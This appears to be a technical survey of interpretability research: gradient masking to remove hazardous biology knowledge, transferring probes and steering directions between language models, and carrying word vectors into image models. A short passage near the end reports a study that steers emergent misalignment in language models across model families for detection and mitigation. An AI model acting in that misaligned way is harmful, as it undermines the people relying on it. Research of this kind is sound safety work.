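After training, the researchers set the biology part to zero. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another without those or the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment (the strict filter). The table shows how much less computing power an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, so a high figure means poor knowledge.

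| Subject | Gradient masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | about 95% | about 95% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography and history | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on general subjects because they used the saved computing power to train on more general text. Gradient masking removed slightly more biology than either filter. It barely lowered performance on distant subjects but hurt performance on neighbouring ones. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since articles on medicine contain biology.

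The 99% figure overstates what the deletion achieved, because the model had never learned much biology. Its penalty on biology was already 85% before the deletion. The researchers also tried a version that gave biology more neurons and let biology articles update some of the shared weights. That model's penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after. A model seems to learn biology better when it can use shared weights, but some of the knowledge then remains after deletion.

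Labelling mistakes had surprisingly little effect. In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish children's stories, leaving 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. The unlabelled text came to 144 million tokens, but after deletion the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several subjects at once. They added a small MLP for each subject beside the main one in every layer, and switched it on or off as needed. In a model with 800 million parameters, they did this for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a subject's module gave about the same losses as never training on that subject's texts, and this held for models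 of up to 5 billion parameters. Training took no more computing power than ordinary training.

A model can still know about a subject it was never trained on, though. In a smaller test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues switched off the module for stories about deadlines. The model still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model does after 61% of its training. A model that had never seen a deadline story matched the ordinary model at 65% of its training, because most of what a model needs to predict these stories can be learned from other stories. Roland and colleagues accept that there may be no way to separate abilities that overlap heavily.

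### Separating knowledge before or after the model learns it

Gradient masking is much less effective on a model that has already learned the subject. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes applying it to a trained mixture-of-experts model, with new experts added to hold knowledge of hazardous biology. After the researchers deleted the new experts, the model still scored 68.4% on a test of that knowledge. Masking had kept new information out of the old experts but had not removed what they already contained. The researchers needed two further mechanisms to move more of it out.

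*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a use of gradient routing that is better suited to finished models. The method, applied to models of up to 32 billion parameters, freezes the original weights and routes new learning into add-ons. This isolates what the model learns from then on, but leaves earlier knowledge where it was.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six copies of the Wikipedia model on the same data, using gradient masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. With more masking, the model's activations for biology and other subjects became further apart, and the biggest change came between 40% and 60%.

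They then left the biology part in place and applied three standard unlearning methods to every copy, using no information about how the models had been trained. For the same amount of forgetting, the ordinary model lost about four times as much of its other knowledge as the most separated models under two of the methods. Under the third it lost 1.3 times as much, a difference small enough to be noise.

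This suggests that some of the collateral damage in ordinary models comes from how they store knowledge, and that training can change it. Masking may also have changed other things about the models, so Wybitul and colleagues can't be sure that separation alone made the difference. But all six models had the same data and unlearning methods, which rules out the two explanations that earlier studies left open.

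## Carrying truth, correctness and sentiment directions between language models

A direction that stands for "true statement" in one language model must be translated before it can be used in another, because two networks can behave identically and still use different coordinates. The translation between toy models A and B was a known rotation, but for real models researchers have to estimate it from examples. Since 2025, several groups have used such estimates to transfer probes, steering directions and whole SAE dictionaries from one language model to another.

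### Fitting the map

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Run both models on the same prompts and record an activation vector from each. The prompts need no labels.
2. Fit a linear map that predicts the receiving model's vectors from the sending model's.
3. Pass the sender's direction through the map and use the result in the receiver.

If h_A is the sender's activation vector for a prompt and h_B is the receiver's, the map has the form h_B ≈ Mh_A + b, where M is a matrix and b is a constant vector. Ridge regression chooses M and b to make this total as small as possible:

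Σ‖h_B − Mh_A − b‖² + λ‖M‖²

The sum runs over all the prompts, and ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. If both models have activations of 4,000 numbers, M has 16 million entries. A few thousand prompts can't determine that many, so many matrices would fit the prompts perfectly but do badly on new text. The penalty favours small entries, and researchers choose its strength λ by testing on prompts they left out of the fit.

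Carrying a direction between models also requires deciding which layers correspond. Most researchers pair layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway through each model. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a network to find the correspondence for 42 pairs of models. The network predicted each receiver layer's activations from a band of neighbouring sender layers, and its predictions were worse on every retrieval measure used when it was limited to one sender layer. Most of the results below rely on maps between single layers, which may therefore miss some of the useful information in the sender.

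### Why steering directions and probes need different rules

Suppose someone steers the sender by adding δ to its activations. The map then predicts

M(h_A + δ) + b = (Mh_A + b) + Mδ,

so the receiver's activations should move by Mδ. The constant b cancels out. A steering direction therefore goes through the forward map M.

A probe w works differently because it reads the number w · h_A, and the receiver has no h_A to read. Someone has to estimate it from h_B with a second map, fitted in the reverse direction: h_A ≈ Nh_B + c. This gives

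w · h_A ≈ w · (Nh_B + c) = (Nᵀw) · h_B + w · c.

The receiver's probe is therefore Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is N with its rows and columns swapped (its transpose). The term w · c adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect which texts score higher.

In a two-dimensional example, let the sender's first number stand for "true" and its second for "formal". When the sender's activation is (x, y), the receiver's is (2x, x + y). A receiver activation (p, q) therefore corresponds to the sender activation (p/2, q − p/2).

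| | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for one statement | (3, 1) | (6, 4) |
| Steering direction for "true" | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Probe for "true" | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Activations after steering | (4, 1) | (8, 5) |
| Probe reading before and after | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |

The sender uses the same vector for reading and steering, but the receiver needs two vectors that point in different directions. Reading with the steering vector, (2, 1), gives a score of 2p + q = 5x + y, so formal sentences look slightly truer than informal ones. Steering with the reading vector, (0.5, 0), makes the statement only 0.25 truer and also makes it 0.25 less formal. If the map is a rotation, Nᵀ equals M, so the two rules give the same vector.

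In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) carried probes and steering directions between real models, using both the right and the wrong rule for each. Truthfulness and sentiment probes carried into Gemma 3 12B with the probe rule reached 86% to 91% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes. With the steering rule, the same probes reached at most 17%, and one did worse than chance. Steering directions carried from Gemma into two other models with the steering rule had 62% to 81% of the effect of those models' own directions, and almost no effect with the probe rule.

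With ridge regression, the probe rule's output, Nᵀw, is exactly the probe obtained by scoring the unlabelled text with the sender's probe and then using those scores as labels to fit a probe on the receiver's activations.

### Correctness and sentiment in 110 pairs of models

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, November 2026) is the largest test so far. It tried all 110 ordered pairs of sender and receiver among 11 models from five families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

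Armstrong and colleagues compute their correctness direction from 50 multiple-choice questions with known answers. For each question, they record the activations for the question followed by each possible answer, then subtract the average activations for the wrong answers from the activations for the right one. The average of these differences is the correctness direction. For a new question, they choose the answer whose activations point furthest along it. They tested this method on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

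Recovery is measured relative to the model's unaided accuracy, when it picks the answer to which it assigns the highest probability as text. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gets 34% of the TruthfulQA questions right this way and 78% with its own correctness direction. If a carried direction raised its accuracy to 68%, the recovery would be (68 − 34)/(78 − 34), or 77%.

The sentiment probe is the difference between the average activations for 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews. The receivers' own probes classify new reviews with 89.5% accuracy on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

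Armstrong and colleagues varied the text used to fit the map. The "ordinary questions" in the table are 5,400 questions on nine subjects. The relevant text is either the possible answers to 200 questions from each test, not marked right or wrong, or 256 unlabelled film reviews.

| Text used to fit the map | Recovery on ARC | Recovery on TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
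| Ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and similar text from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary questions and relevant text | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions, but carrying a random direction | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

A negative recovery means answers chosen using the carried direction are worse than the model's unaided answers. Random directions do about as well as guessing, so the map alone doesn't explain the real directions' results. But the 16% recovery on ARC has a 95% interval from −23% to 46%, so with ordinary questions the ARC direction may not have transferred at all.

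When the map included relevant text, it made little difference whether the models belonged to the same family: recovery on TruthfulQA was 99% within families and 98% across them. The directions also transferred between instruction-tuned models and base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. Recovery there was 93% to 101% for TruthfulQA and sentiment, and 61% to 92% for ARC.

On ARC, recovery depended on the sender's size. Every sender with at least 2.6 billion parameters had a recovery of 86% or more, while the two smallest ranged from −25% to 89% depending on the receiver. Those two models' ARC directions hardly improve their own answers, or make them worse, so they may not have had a good direction to send.

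Armstrong and colleagues used these directions only for reading, but carried them through the forward map, which is only for steering according to the derivation above. This works because each direction is a difference between averages, and the forward map turns the sender's difference into an estimate of the receiver's. They measured recovery against the receiver's own difference, so 98% means that the carried direction does about as well as that difference. A more carefully fitted probe in the receiver might outperform both.

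### Coverage

Ordinary questions worked surprisingly badly for ARC, given that 600 of them came from ARC itself. But those questions had no answers attached, whereas the correctness direction applies to activations from a question followed by a possible answer, so the map was fitted to the wrong kind of activation.

This matters because ridge regression shrinks a direction most along the axes where the sender's activations vary least. Suppose the activations on the map's training text vary independently along each axis, with total squared variation sᵢ along axis i. The fit in effect multiplies the direction's component along that axis by sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ) before translating it, where λ is the ridge penalty. This factor is close to 1 where the activations vary a lot and falls to 0 where they don't vary at all, which removes that component. The coverage score c is the direction's length after this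 shrinking divided by its length before.

Suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8), λ is 1, and the text has a variation of 99 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. The factors are 0.99 and 0.2, so the direction becomes (0.594, 0.16) and its coverage is 0.62. Rescaling restores the length, but the direction still points 38 degrees away from where it should.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that this shrinking is the only systematic error if the two models are related by a fixed linear map plus random noise. On average, the angle θ between the carried direction and the receiver's own satisfies

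sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²),

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. With κ = 1, a coverage of 0.9 limits the angle to 26 degrees and a coverage of 0.99 limits it to 8. For some pairs κ is much larger, and then the bound may guarantee nothing.

The coverage score needs no labels from the receiver, so researchers can compute it before trying a carried direction. For the ARC direction, it averaged 0.31 with the mathematics map, 0.58 with ordinary questions and 0.83 with relevant text added. Across all maps and pairs, its rank correlation with recovery was 0.71 on ARC and 0.68 on TruthfulQA, and its correlation with sentiment performance was 0.45. The score is better at showing whether a map's training text was suitable than which models suit each other, since it usually didn't predict which pairs would do best when the training text stayed the same.

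The mathematics map is an extreme case of low coverage. It was trained on 600 math word problems. These vary little in the ways that distinguish a right answer from a wrong one or a good review from a bad one, so the map lost most of each direction.

The same thing happens to whole activations. Halfway through the models, a map that Armstrong and colleagues fitted on one subject explained 48% of the variance in the receiver's activations on new text about that subject. On the other eight subjects, its predictions were usually worse than guessing each subject's average activation. Some of the same researchers had earlier reported this as a failure of maps to work across subjects. But a single map fitted on all nine subjects worked about as well on each as the map fitted on that subject alone, so the failure came from the choice of text used to fit the map rather than from a deep incompatibility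 between subjects.

Coverage depends on having both models' activations for the kinds of text where a direction matters, which requires knowing what those kinds are. That is easy for film reviews but would be harder for a concept such as deception, because nobody can be sure of collecting every relevant kind of text.

A map can carry one direction well even if it predicts the rest of the receiving model's activations poorly. The nine-subject map explained only 38% of the variance in the receivers' activations three quarters of the way through the models, the depth used for correctness and sentiment. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to move a single concept without the rest.

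### What the sender contributes

If a map needs text of the relevant kind, the receiver might find the direction in that text by itself. Armstrong and colleagues checked this by taking the direction along which the receiver's activations on the same unlabelled text varied most. On ARC, this direction did worse than the unaided model. On TruthfulQA, it recovered 86%, compared with 98% for the carried direction. On sentiment, it was about 22 percentage points less accurate than the receiver's own probe, even after the researchers chose the better of its two signs.

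The sender therefore supplied useful information about which of the receiver's many directions separates right from wrong or positive from negative. A carried ARC direction is as useful as an estimated 25 labelled questions in the receiver. The sender's labels were even more useful when text was scarce. A sentiment probe carried using 10 unlabelled reviews was 9 points more accurate than one built in the receiver from 10 labelled reviews.

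This saving disappears if labels are easy to get. With 200 labelled ARC questions, a direction built in the receiver recovered 109% of the yardstick, while the carried direction recovered 88%. The yardstick used only 50 labelled questions.

### Why the best probe is not the best steering direction

A probe and a steering direction can differ even within one model. Suppose true and false statements differ on average by (1, 1), and that within each group the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9. A good probe should mostly ignore the second number because it is noisy. Under standard statistical assumptions, the best probe is (1, 1/9), which separates the groups by 1.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.63 for (1, 1). But making a typical false statement look like a typical true one requires adding (1, 1), which is 39 degrees away from the best probe.

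Sadeghi and Becker tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, using TruthfulQA answers for truthfulness and Yelp reviews for sentiment. They computed a series of directions

w ∝ (Σ + kI)⁻¹Δ,

where Δ is the difference between the two groups' averages, Σ measures how activations vary within the groups, and I is the identity matrix. With a small k, the direction accounts for the noise, as the probe (1, 1/9) does. As k grows, the direction turns toward Δ.

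To measure detection, they paired examples that have the concept with examples that lack it and counted how often the example with the concept scored higher. Guessing would give 50%. They measured steering by how much it increased the model's preference for true answers or positive words. Since stronger steering usually has more effect, they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

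The best probe and the best steering direction were different for both concepts in all three models. The best probes were right 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for probes that used the plain difference Δ. The best steering directions were always closer to Δ than the best probes were. Repeating the comparison at ten depths gave the same result in 59 of 60 combinations of concept, model and depth.

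The size of the gap depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of Δ. For sentiment, it steered about as well as Δ, and a direction between the two had 27% to 56% more effect. But the texts used for the probe were longer than the steering prompts. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, this advantage disappeared in two of the three models and shrank in the third.

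Gemma is the clearest case. As a probe for truthfulness, its plain difference vector is right only 60% of the time, yet steering along it makes the model favour true answers. Most of the vector apparently consists of variation unrelated to truth, which makes the probe inaccurate but doesn't prevent steering from working.

### One concept or two

Sadeghi and Becker then carried both kinds of direction between the three models, using a separate rule for each kind and maps fitted on 12,800 passages of neutral text. This gave six ordered pairs of models for each concept.

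| | Truthfulness | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Above-chance performance kept by carried probes | 81–91% | 86–91% |
| Effect kept by carried steering directions | 44–69% | 65–93% |

Probes kept more than steering directions did in 11 of the 12 cases. But before the experiments, the researchers had decided that keeping 80% or more would count as strong sharing of a concept between two models, and less than 50% as weak. By this rule, nine cases were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the two thresholds. One case showed strong sharing for probes and weak sharing for steering, and the other two showed strong sharing for both.

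There are two reasons to treat the gap as a tendency. The 12 cases involve only three models, so they aren't independent. The probe percentages also overstate how much the probes kept, because a probe that loses a third of its separation between the groups can still keep 85% of its above-chance performance. By a measure that corrects for this, the probes kept 65% to 79% and were ahead in nine cases.

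The choice of text may also explain part of the loss. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the truthfulness and sentiment texts, which were not used to fit them. Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that adding unlabelled text of the right kind would help, perhaps more for steering than for probes that already perform almost as well as they can.

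Whether truthfulness counts as one direction or two depends on what someone wants to copy. Within one model, the two directions are related by the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how their numbers vary together. Multiplying the best probe by this matrix gives a vector that points along Δ. In the example above, multiplying the entries of (1, 1/9) by the variances 1 and 9 gives (1, 1). In principle, someone could therefore copy only the probe and compute a steering direction using the covariance of the receiving model's unlabelled activations, but this covariance is hard to estimate because researchers often have fewer examples than the activations have dimensions.

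But covariance reflects the text a model has processed, so it differs between models. Two models can classify the same statements as true while differing in which other features vary with truth. Anyone who copies "true statement" as a single vector has to choose whether it should detect true statements or produce them, and should expect it to do worse at the other task.

More than one direction may work for steering the same concept in a model. When Sadeghi and Becker carried sentiment directions from Llama and Qwen into Gemma, the results were almost at right angles to Gemma's own Δ, pointed slightly away from it, and were no closer to it than directions computed from shuffled labels. They still had 72% and 70% of its effect, so judging the transfers by angle alone would have wrongly suggested that they failed.

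### Carrying whole dictionaries

Each latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) already has separate vectors for the two roles, an encoder vector for reading and a decoder vector for writing. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) uses this to transfer entire dictionaries from smaller models to larger ones in the same family. The method maps an activation from the larger model down to the smaller one, applies the smaller model's SAE and maps the result back up. These steps can be combined into a single new SAE whose encoder vectors follow the probe rule and whose decoder vectors follow the steering rule.

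The carried dictionaries were poor until the researchers trained them further. The share of variance left unexplained rose from 21% in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to 42% in the 9-billion one, and from 11% to 39% for two GPT-2 models. This is partly because a carried dictionary can describe only as many dimensions as the smaller model has, and the larger model has more.

A carried dictionary is still a good starting point for training. In a pair of small Pythia models, starting from one took 30% to 50% less computing power to reach about 90% explained variance than training from scratch did, even counting the computing power used for the map. Many latents therefore landed near useful positions, but the dictionary as a whole needed more training.

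Latents also differed in how well they transferred. Chen and colleagues separated those that respond to the structure of a sentence, such as the last comma in a list, from those that respond to its subject. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, but subject latents tended to transfer either very well or very badly, so the average for a whole dictionary is a poor guide to how well a particular concept will transfer.

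Steering a model to reply in another language gave similarly uneven results. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B replied in the intended language when no prompt asked for it.

| Language | Direction found in the 9B model | Direction carried from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

Directions for languages that are common on the web carried over better. Chen and colleagues fitted the map on web text that is mostly English, so low coverage of the less common languages could explain much of the difference, although they didn't test this. For French, the carried direction had a recovery of more than 700% because the native direction barely worked, so a high recovery doesn't necessarily mean that a direction was copied well.

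In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) suggest that linear maps should work between any two models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), because such models represent parts of one larger shared space. They carried steering directions from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, including one that made the larger model bring up dogs. On a range of multiple-choice tasks, the carried directions shifted the larger model's answers much as its own directions did.

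The paper's formula for a carried direction, Mδ + b, keeps the constant b, which should cancel. Every carried direction therefore includes the same added vector, whatever its concept. This may have little effect when Mδ is long compared with b, but it makes the results harder to interpret.

Bello and colleagues expected transfer between model families to be harder because different tokenizers split the same text differently. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this mismatch by recording activations only at the last token of each prompt. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) instead took each latent's or neuron's strongest activation in a passage. They used labelled SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B to search models from other families. For example, they used the latent for chess terms to find neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that activate on chess commentary. A rotation worked best of the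 five kinds of map they compared.

### Small models and random directions

Two other studies from 2026 are less encouraging. Agarwal, in *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models*, found that steering directions carried between models work for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and less well in smaller ones, as Armstrong and colleagues report. Reading concepts with probes seems to depend less on model size. Chen and colleagues carried probes from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million, where they were about as accurate as the larger model's own.

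A more serious challenge comes from Syed's *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment Across Language Model Families*, which used ridge regression to carry a direction for misaligned behaviour between four model families. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the carried direction changed the models' behaviour, which on its own would look like a successful transfer, but random directions changed it about as much.

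Random directions are a bigger problem for steering than for reading, because a random push can change a model's behavior just by disrupting it, while a random probe has almost no chance of telling true statements from false ones. Sadeghi and Becker saw some of this disruption effect when they steered models toward saying they didn't know an answer. Among questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering along a model's own direction produced admissions of ignorance on 18% to 44%, compared with 1% to 9% for a random direction with the same side effects.

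The conflict with Syed may have several causes. The map may have covered text about misalignment poorly, or "misaligned behaviour" may be too varied for one direction to represent. Any large disturbance may also bring out such behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues never steered with truth, correctness or sentiment directions, so their controls don't settle this for those concepts. Sadeghi and Becker's results from three models are still the best evidence that steering for truthfulness transfers between models.

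### What the receiver must already have

All these methods rely on the receiver already representing the concept. With ridge regression, a carried direction, whether for probing or steering, is a weighted sum of the receiver's own activations on the text used to fit the map, after subtracting their average. The sender affects only the weights, so if the receiver's activations didn't distinguish true statements from false ones, no choice of weights would produce a probe that did. Steering also requires the receiver to use the concept, whereas a carried probe can read a concept that the receiver computes but doesn't use.

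Recovery can't measure what happens when the concept is missing from the receiver, because it divides by the effect of the receiver's own direction. Armstrong and colleagues therefore excluded two receivers from the ARC results, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, whose own directions improved their answers by less than 5 points. But a weak direction doesn't prove that the concept is absent. Qwen2.5 1.5B's own sentiment probe was only 67% accurate, and probes carried over from other models did better, so its activations contained more information about sentiment than the probe trained on its own labelled examples had detected.

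## Moving the word "elephant" from a text model into image models

Murphy and Brostow took the direction for a word such as "elephant" from a language model and added it to models that recognize or generate images. They also limited the map between models to a rotation, which, unlike a ridge-regression map, can't stretch or shear the space. Moving a truth or sentiment direction between two language models is easier, because both models process text.

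### The Jacobian lens

Their directions come from the Jacobian lens, a method that Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026 and applied to Claude models. It doesn't compare texts with and without elephants. Instead, it finds the direction at a chosen layer that most raises the model's tendency to produce the word "elephant", either at the current position or later. It works like this:

1. The model's last step scores each word by taking the dot product of the final activations with a readout vector u for that word.
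2. A small change to the activations h at the chosen layer changes the final activations almost linearly, so a matrix can describe the effect. This matrix is the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th final number for each unit of change in the j-th number of h.
3. Researchers add up the Jacobians for the current position and all later ones, then average the result over many texts and starting positions. This gives a single matrix J for the layer.
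4. The word's lens vector is v = Jᵀu.

In symbols, with p for the position of the change and p′ for the position of its effect,

J = average of Σ ∂h_final(p′)/∂h(p), summed over p′ ≥ p.

Suppose a model has two activations, and the Jacobian has rows (1, 3) and (0, 1) for one text and (1, 1) and (0, 1) for another. Their average J has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). If the readout vectors are (1, 0) for "elephant" and (0, 1) for "dog", the lens vectors are (1, 2) and (0, 1). Adding one unit along (1, 2) raises the "elephant" score by 2.24 on average, while adding the readout vector (1, 0) raises it by 1. The step along (1, 2) also raises the "dog" score by 0.89, because the two lens vectors are not perpendicular.

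The linear approximation gets worse as more layers lie between the change and the output. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain why the lens fails in early layers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, the lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens also provides vectors only for single tokens, so a word that the tokenizer splits into pieces, as it may with "photoperiodism", has no vector of its own.

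The vectors work well within a single model. Murphy and Brostow tested 19 language models. In 18 of them, adding a word's lens vector made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the words tested.

### Testing the rotation on new words

To carry a word between two language models, Murphy and Brostow computed lens vectors for 6,000 other words in both models and subtracted each model's average vector. They stacked the results in two matrices, X for the sender and Y for the receiver, with one word per row. The best-fitting rotation comes from the singular value decomposition

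YᵀX = UΣVᵀ,

which splits the matrix into a rotation, a stretch along separate axes and another rotation. Leaving out the stretch Σ gives the map R = UVᵀ.

They then tested the map on 300 words that shared no stem with the 6,000 used to fit it, so a map tested on "elephant" had not been fitted on "elephants". The tests covered 56 pairs of sender and receiver from different families, drawn from 17 models. In late layers, the carried vector made the intended word the top choice among 2,500 candidates in at least 96.9% of cases for every model size. It raised the word's log-probability by 17.6 on average, compared with 17.3 for the receiver's own vector.

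The transfer was nearly complete for the intended word. The paper's main figure for language models is that a rotation recovers 92% of what the best linear map achieves, but this measures how well the transferred vector reproduces the effects on other words.

### The neighbours that come along

Pushing a model toward "dog" raises the score of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow measured how each push changed the scores of 2,499 other words. They then calculated the rank correlation between the changes caused by the carried vector and those caused by the receiver's own vector.

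| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation, after evening out each model's axes | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation fitted on mismatched words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The 92% is the first row divided by the third. The second row shows that most of the missing 8% comes from differences in scale along each model's own axes.

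The other words that a carried vector affects seem to depend mainly on the receiving model. When two models from different families are each steered with their own vector for the same word, the changes in other words correlate at only about 0.44 to 0.51. The changes caused by a carried vector are more similar than that to the changes caused by the receiver's own vector. A carried "dog" vector therefore brings up roughly the words that the receiver connects with dogs, even where the sender's connections differ.

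This makes it hard to call the transferred word a separate unit. Pushing the receiver toward "dog" along this direction also pushes it toward "puppy", and a perfect copy would have the same side effect. Moving one word also requires thousands of others, because the map is fitted on them. The transferred "elephant" is a weighted sum of the receiver's own vectors for other words, as in ridge regression.

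The same map can then carry much more than one word. In a further test, Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations to the activations for 6,000 single words, then used those rotations to carry directions for character traits between chat models. On average, the carried directions had 57% of the effect of the native ones, although the fit had not included any traits.

That test used ordinary activations, which also work well between language models. With the best linear map, the activations' side effects matched the receiver's at 0.89. The lens is more useful with images, because it can assign a vector to "elephant" in a layer that contains no words.

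### Changing what a model sees

Qwen3-VL, a model from Alibaba, answers questions about images. Its vision encoder cuts the image into small patches, processes them, and passes the results to a language model. The encoder has no vocabulary, but the lens can trace the model's one-word answers back to the patches, which gives every word a vector in the encoder.

Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations on 1,446 words from four language models, three of which had been trained only on text. They subtracted the vector for "dog" from the vector for "elephant", rotated the result, and added it to the patches of a dog photo. In one test, they put two dog photos side by side and added the vector to only one half. Across 24 pairs of objects, the smallest Qwen3-VL model named the new object in that half alone 92% of the time. It did so 100% of the time with its own vector, and 90% of the time when the half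 contained a real photo of the new object. A rotation fitted on mismatched words never worked. When they added the rotated vector to a whole image, the success rate was 87%, compared with 99% for the model's own vector.

To check whether the carried vector simply makes the model say "elephant" whatever the image shows, the researchers asked questions that didn't name the object, such as whether it was alive or had wheels. When the correct answers for the old and new objects differed, the steered model gave the new object's answer 74% of the time. Writing the new object's name in the prompt produced that answer only 17% to 21% of the time. But the vector also made the model name the new object for 26% of plain grey images, so part of the effect is a bias toward a particular answer.

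Qwen3-VL had also learned from images paired with text, and its visual lens vectors are traced back from its own words. A transfer from a text model therefore depends partly on the two models relating words in the same way. GloVe vectors, which are built only from counts of which words occur together, changed the reported object 51% of the time when rotated into Qwen3-VL.

The same caution applies more strongly to SDXL, an image generator. Murphy and Brostow added the carried-over vectors to the output of SDXL's two text encoders, which turn the prompt into numbers, and did not change the part that draws the image. In one example, SDXL drew a fish when given a prompt for a photo of a wardrobe.

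| Vector added to SDXL's text encoding | Images showing the new object |
|---|---|
| SDXL's own | 89% |
| Carried by the best linear map | 66% |
| Carried by a rotation | 55% |
| GloVe, carried by a rotation | 43% |

These figures cover 40 kinds of object. On 229 others, the rotation succeeded only 26% of the time and the best linear map 32%.

### Classifiers trained without text

A stricter test uses image classifiers that have never processed text. Murphy and Brostow chose 19 vision transformers trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection, with each category labeled only by a number. They later matched the numbers to English names, fitted a rotation on fewer than 600 categories, and tested it on 120 others. They left categories closely related to the test categories out of the fit.

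The rotation helped in both directions for all 437 combinations of classifier and language model, but its effect was much smaller than the native one. The first two columns of the table show how much the target's score rose relative to the alternatives.

| Direction of transfer | Carried vector | Receiver's own vector | Share of the native effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model to classifier | 3.10 | 13.5 | 23% |
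| Classifier to language model | 3.11 | 15.7 | 20% |

A rise of 3.1 multiplies the odds by about 20, which is a substantial effect. The best linear map reached only 27% and 23%, so the restriction to rotations explains little of the shortfall. The share also depends on the strength of the native vector used for comparison. When Murphy and Brostow carried ordinary activations from classifiers to language models, the share was 44%, mostly because the native activation vector was weaker. The rise was again about 3.

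About two-thirds of the rise in a classifier's score also went to sibling categories, which are next to the target in WordNet, a database of how English words relate. If the target were one breed of dog, most of the push would be toward similar dogs. The target rose more than all its siblings in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. Text models and image classifiers therefore seem to match on the general kind of object much more than on the specific one. Even this match partly reflects human language, because ImageNet's categories come from WordNet.

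The method fails for some well-known vision models. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images without labels, so the researchers trained a simple linear classifier on top of each to get readout vectors. The resulting lens vectors agreed with language models less than lens vectors from the same networks with random weights, and agreement fell as the networks grew. The trained networks' ordinary activations agreed with language models better than their lens vectors did. CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learn to match images with captions, showed some agreement, but nearly all of it came from the half of the model that processes text.

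Murphy and Brostow conclude that a model probably has to be trained end to end to produce meaningful outputs such as words or categories. Their results with V-JEPA 2, a video model, don't fully fit this conclusion. Its encoder learned without labels, and Meta later trained a small classifier on top, yet rotations transferred actions between it and ordinary video classifiers about as well as the best linear map did. The classifier's attention layers may explain why this result differs from the one for DINO, where they used a linear classifier.

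### How normalization fixes the angles

In most transformers, a normalization layer rescales the input each block takes from the residual stream. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by a constant. This prevents a change of basis from stretching the network's activations freely. Without that constraint, there would be no reason to expect a rotation to match two models.

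Suppose someone doubles the first of two activations. Leaving out the constant, normalization gives:

| Activations | Normalized | Doubled along the first axis, then normalized |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.89, 0.45) |

To undo the stretch, the next layer would need a matrix that leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1) alone but moves (0.89, 0.45) back to (0.71, 0.71). No such matrix exists, because a matrix that leaves the first two vectors alone leaves every vector alone. A rotation can be undone because it doesn't change lengths. Murphy and Brostow prove that RMSNorm allows only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. LayerNorm, the other common version, allows one more change, but that change doesn't affect lens vectors.

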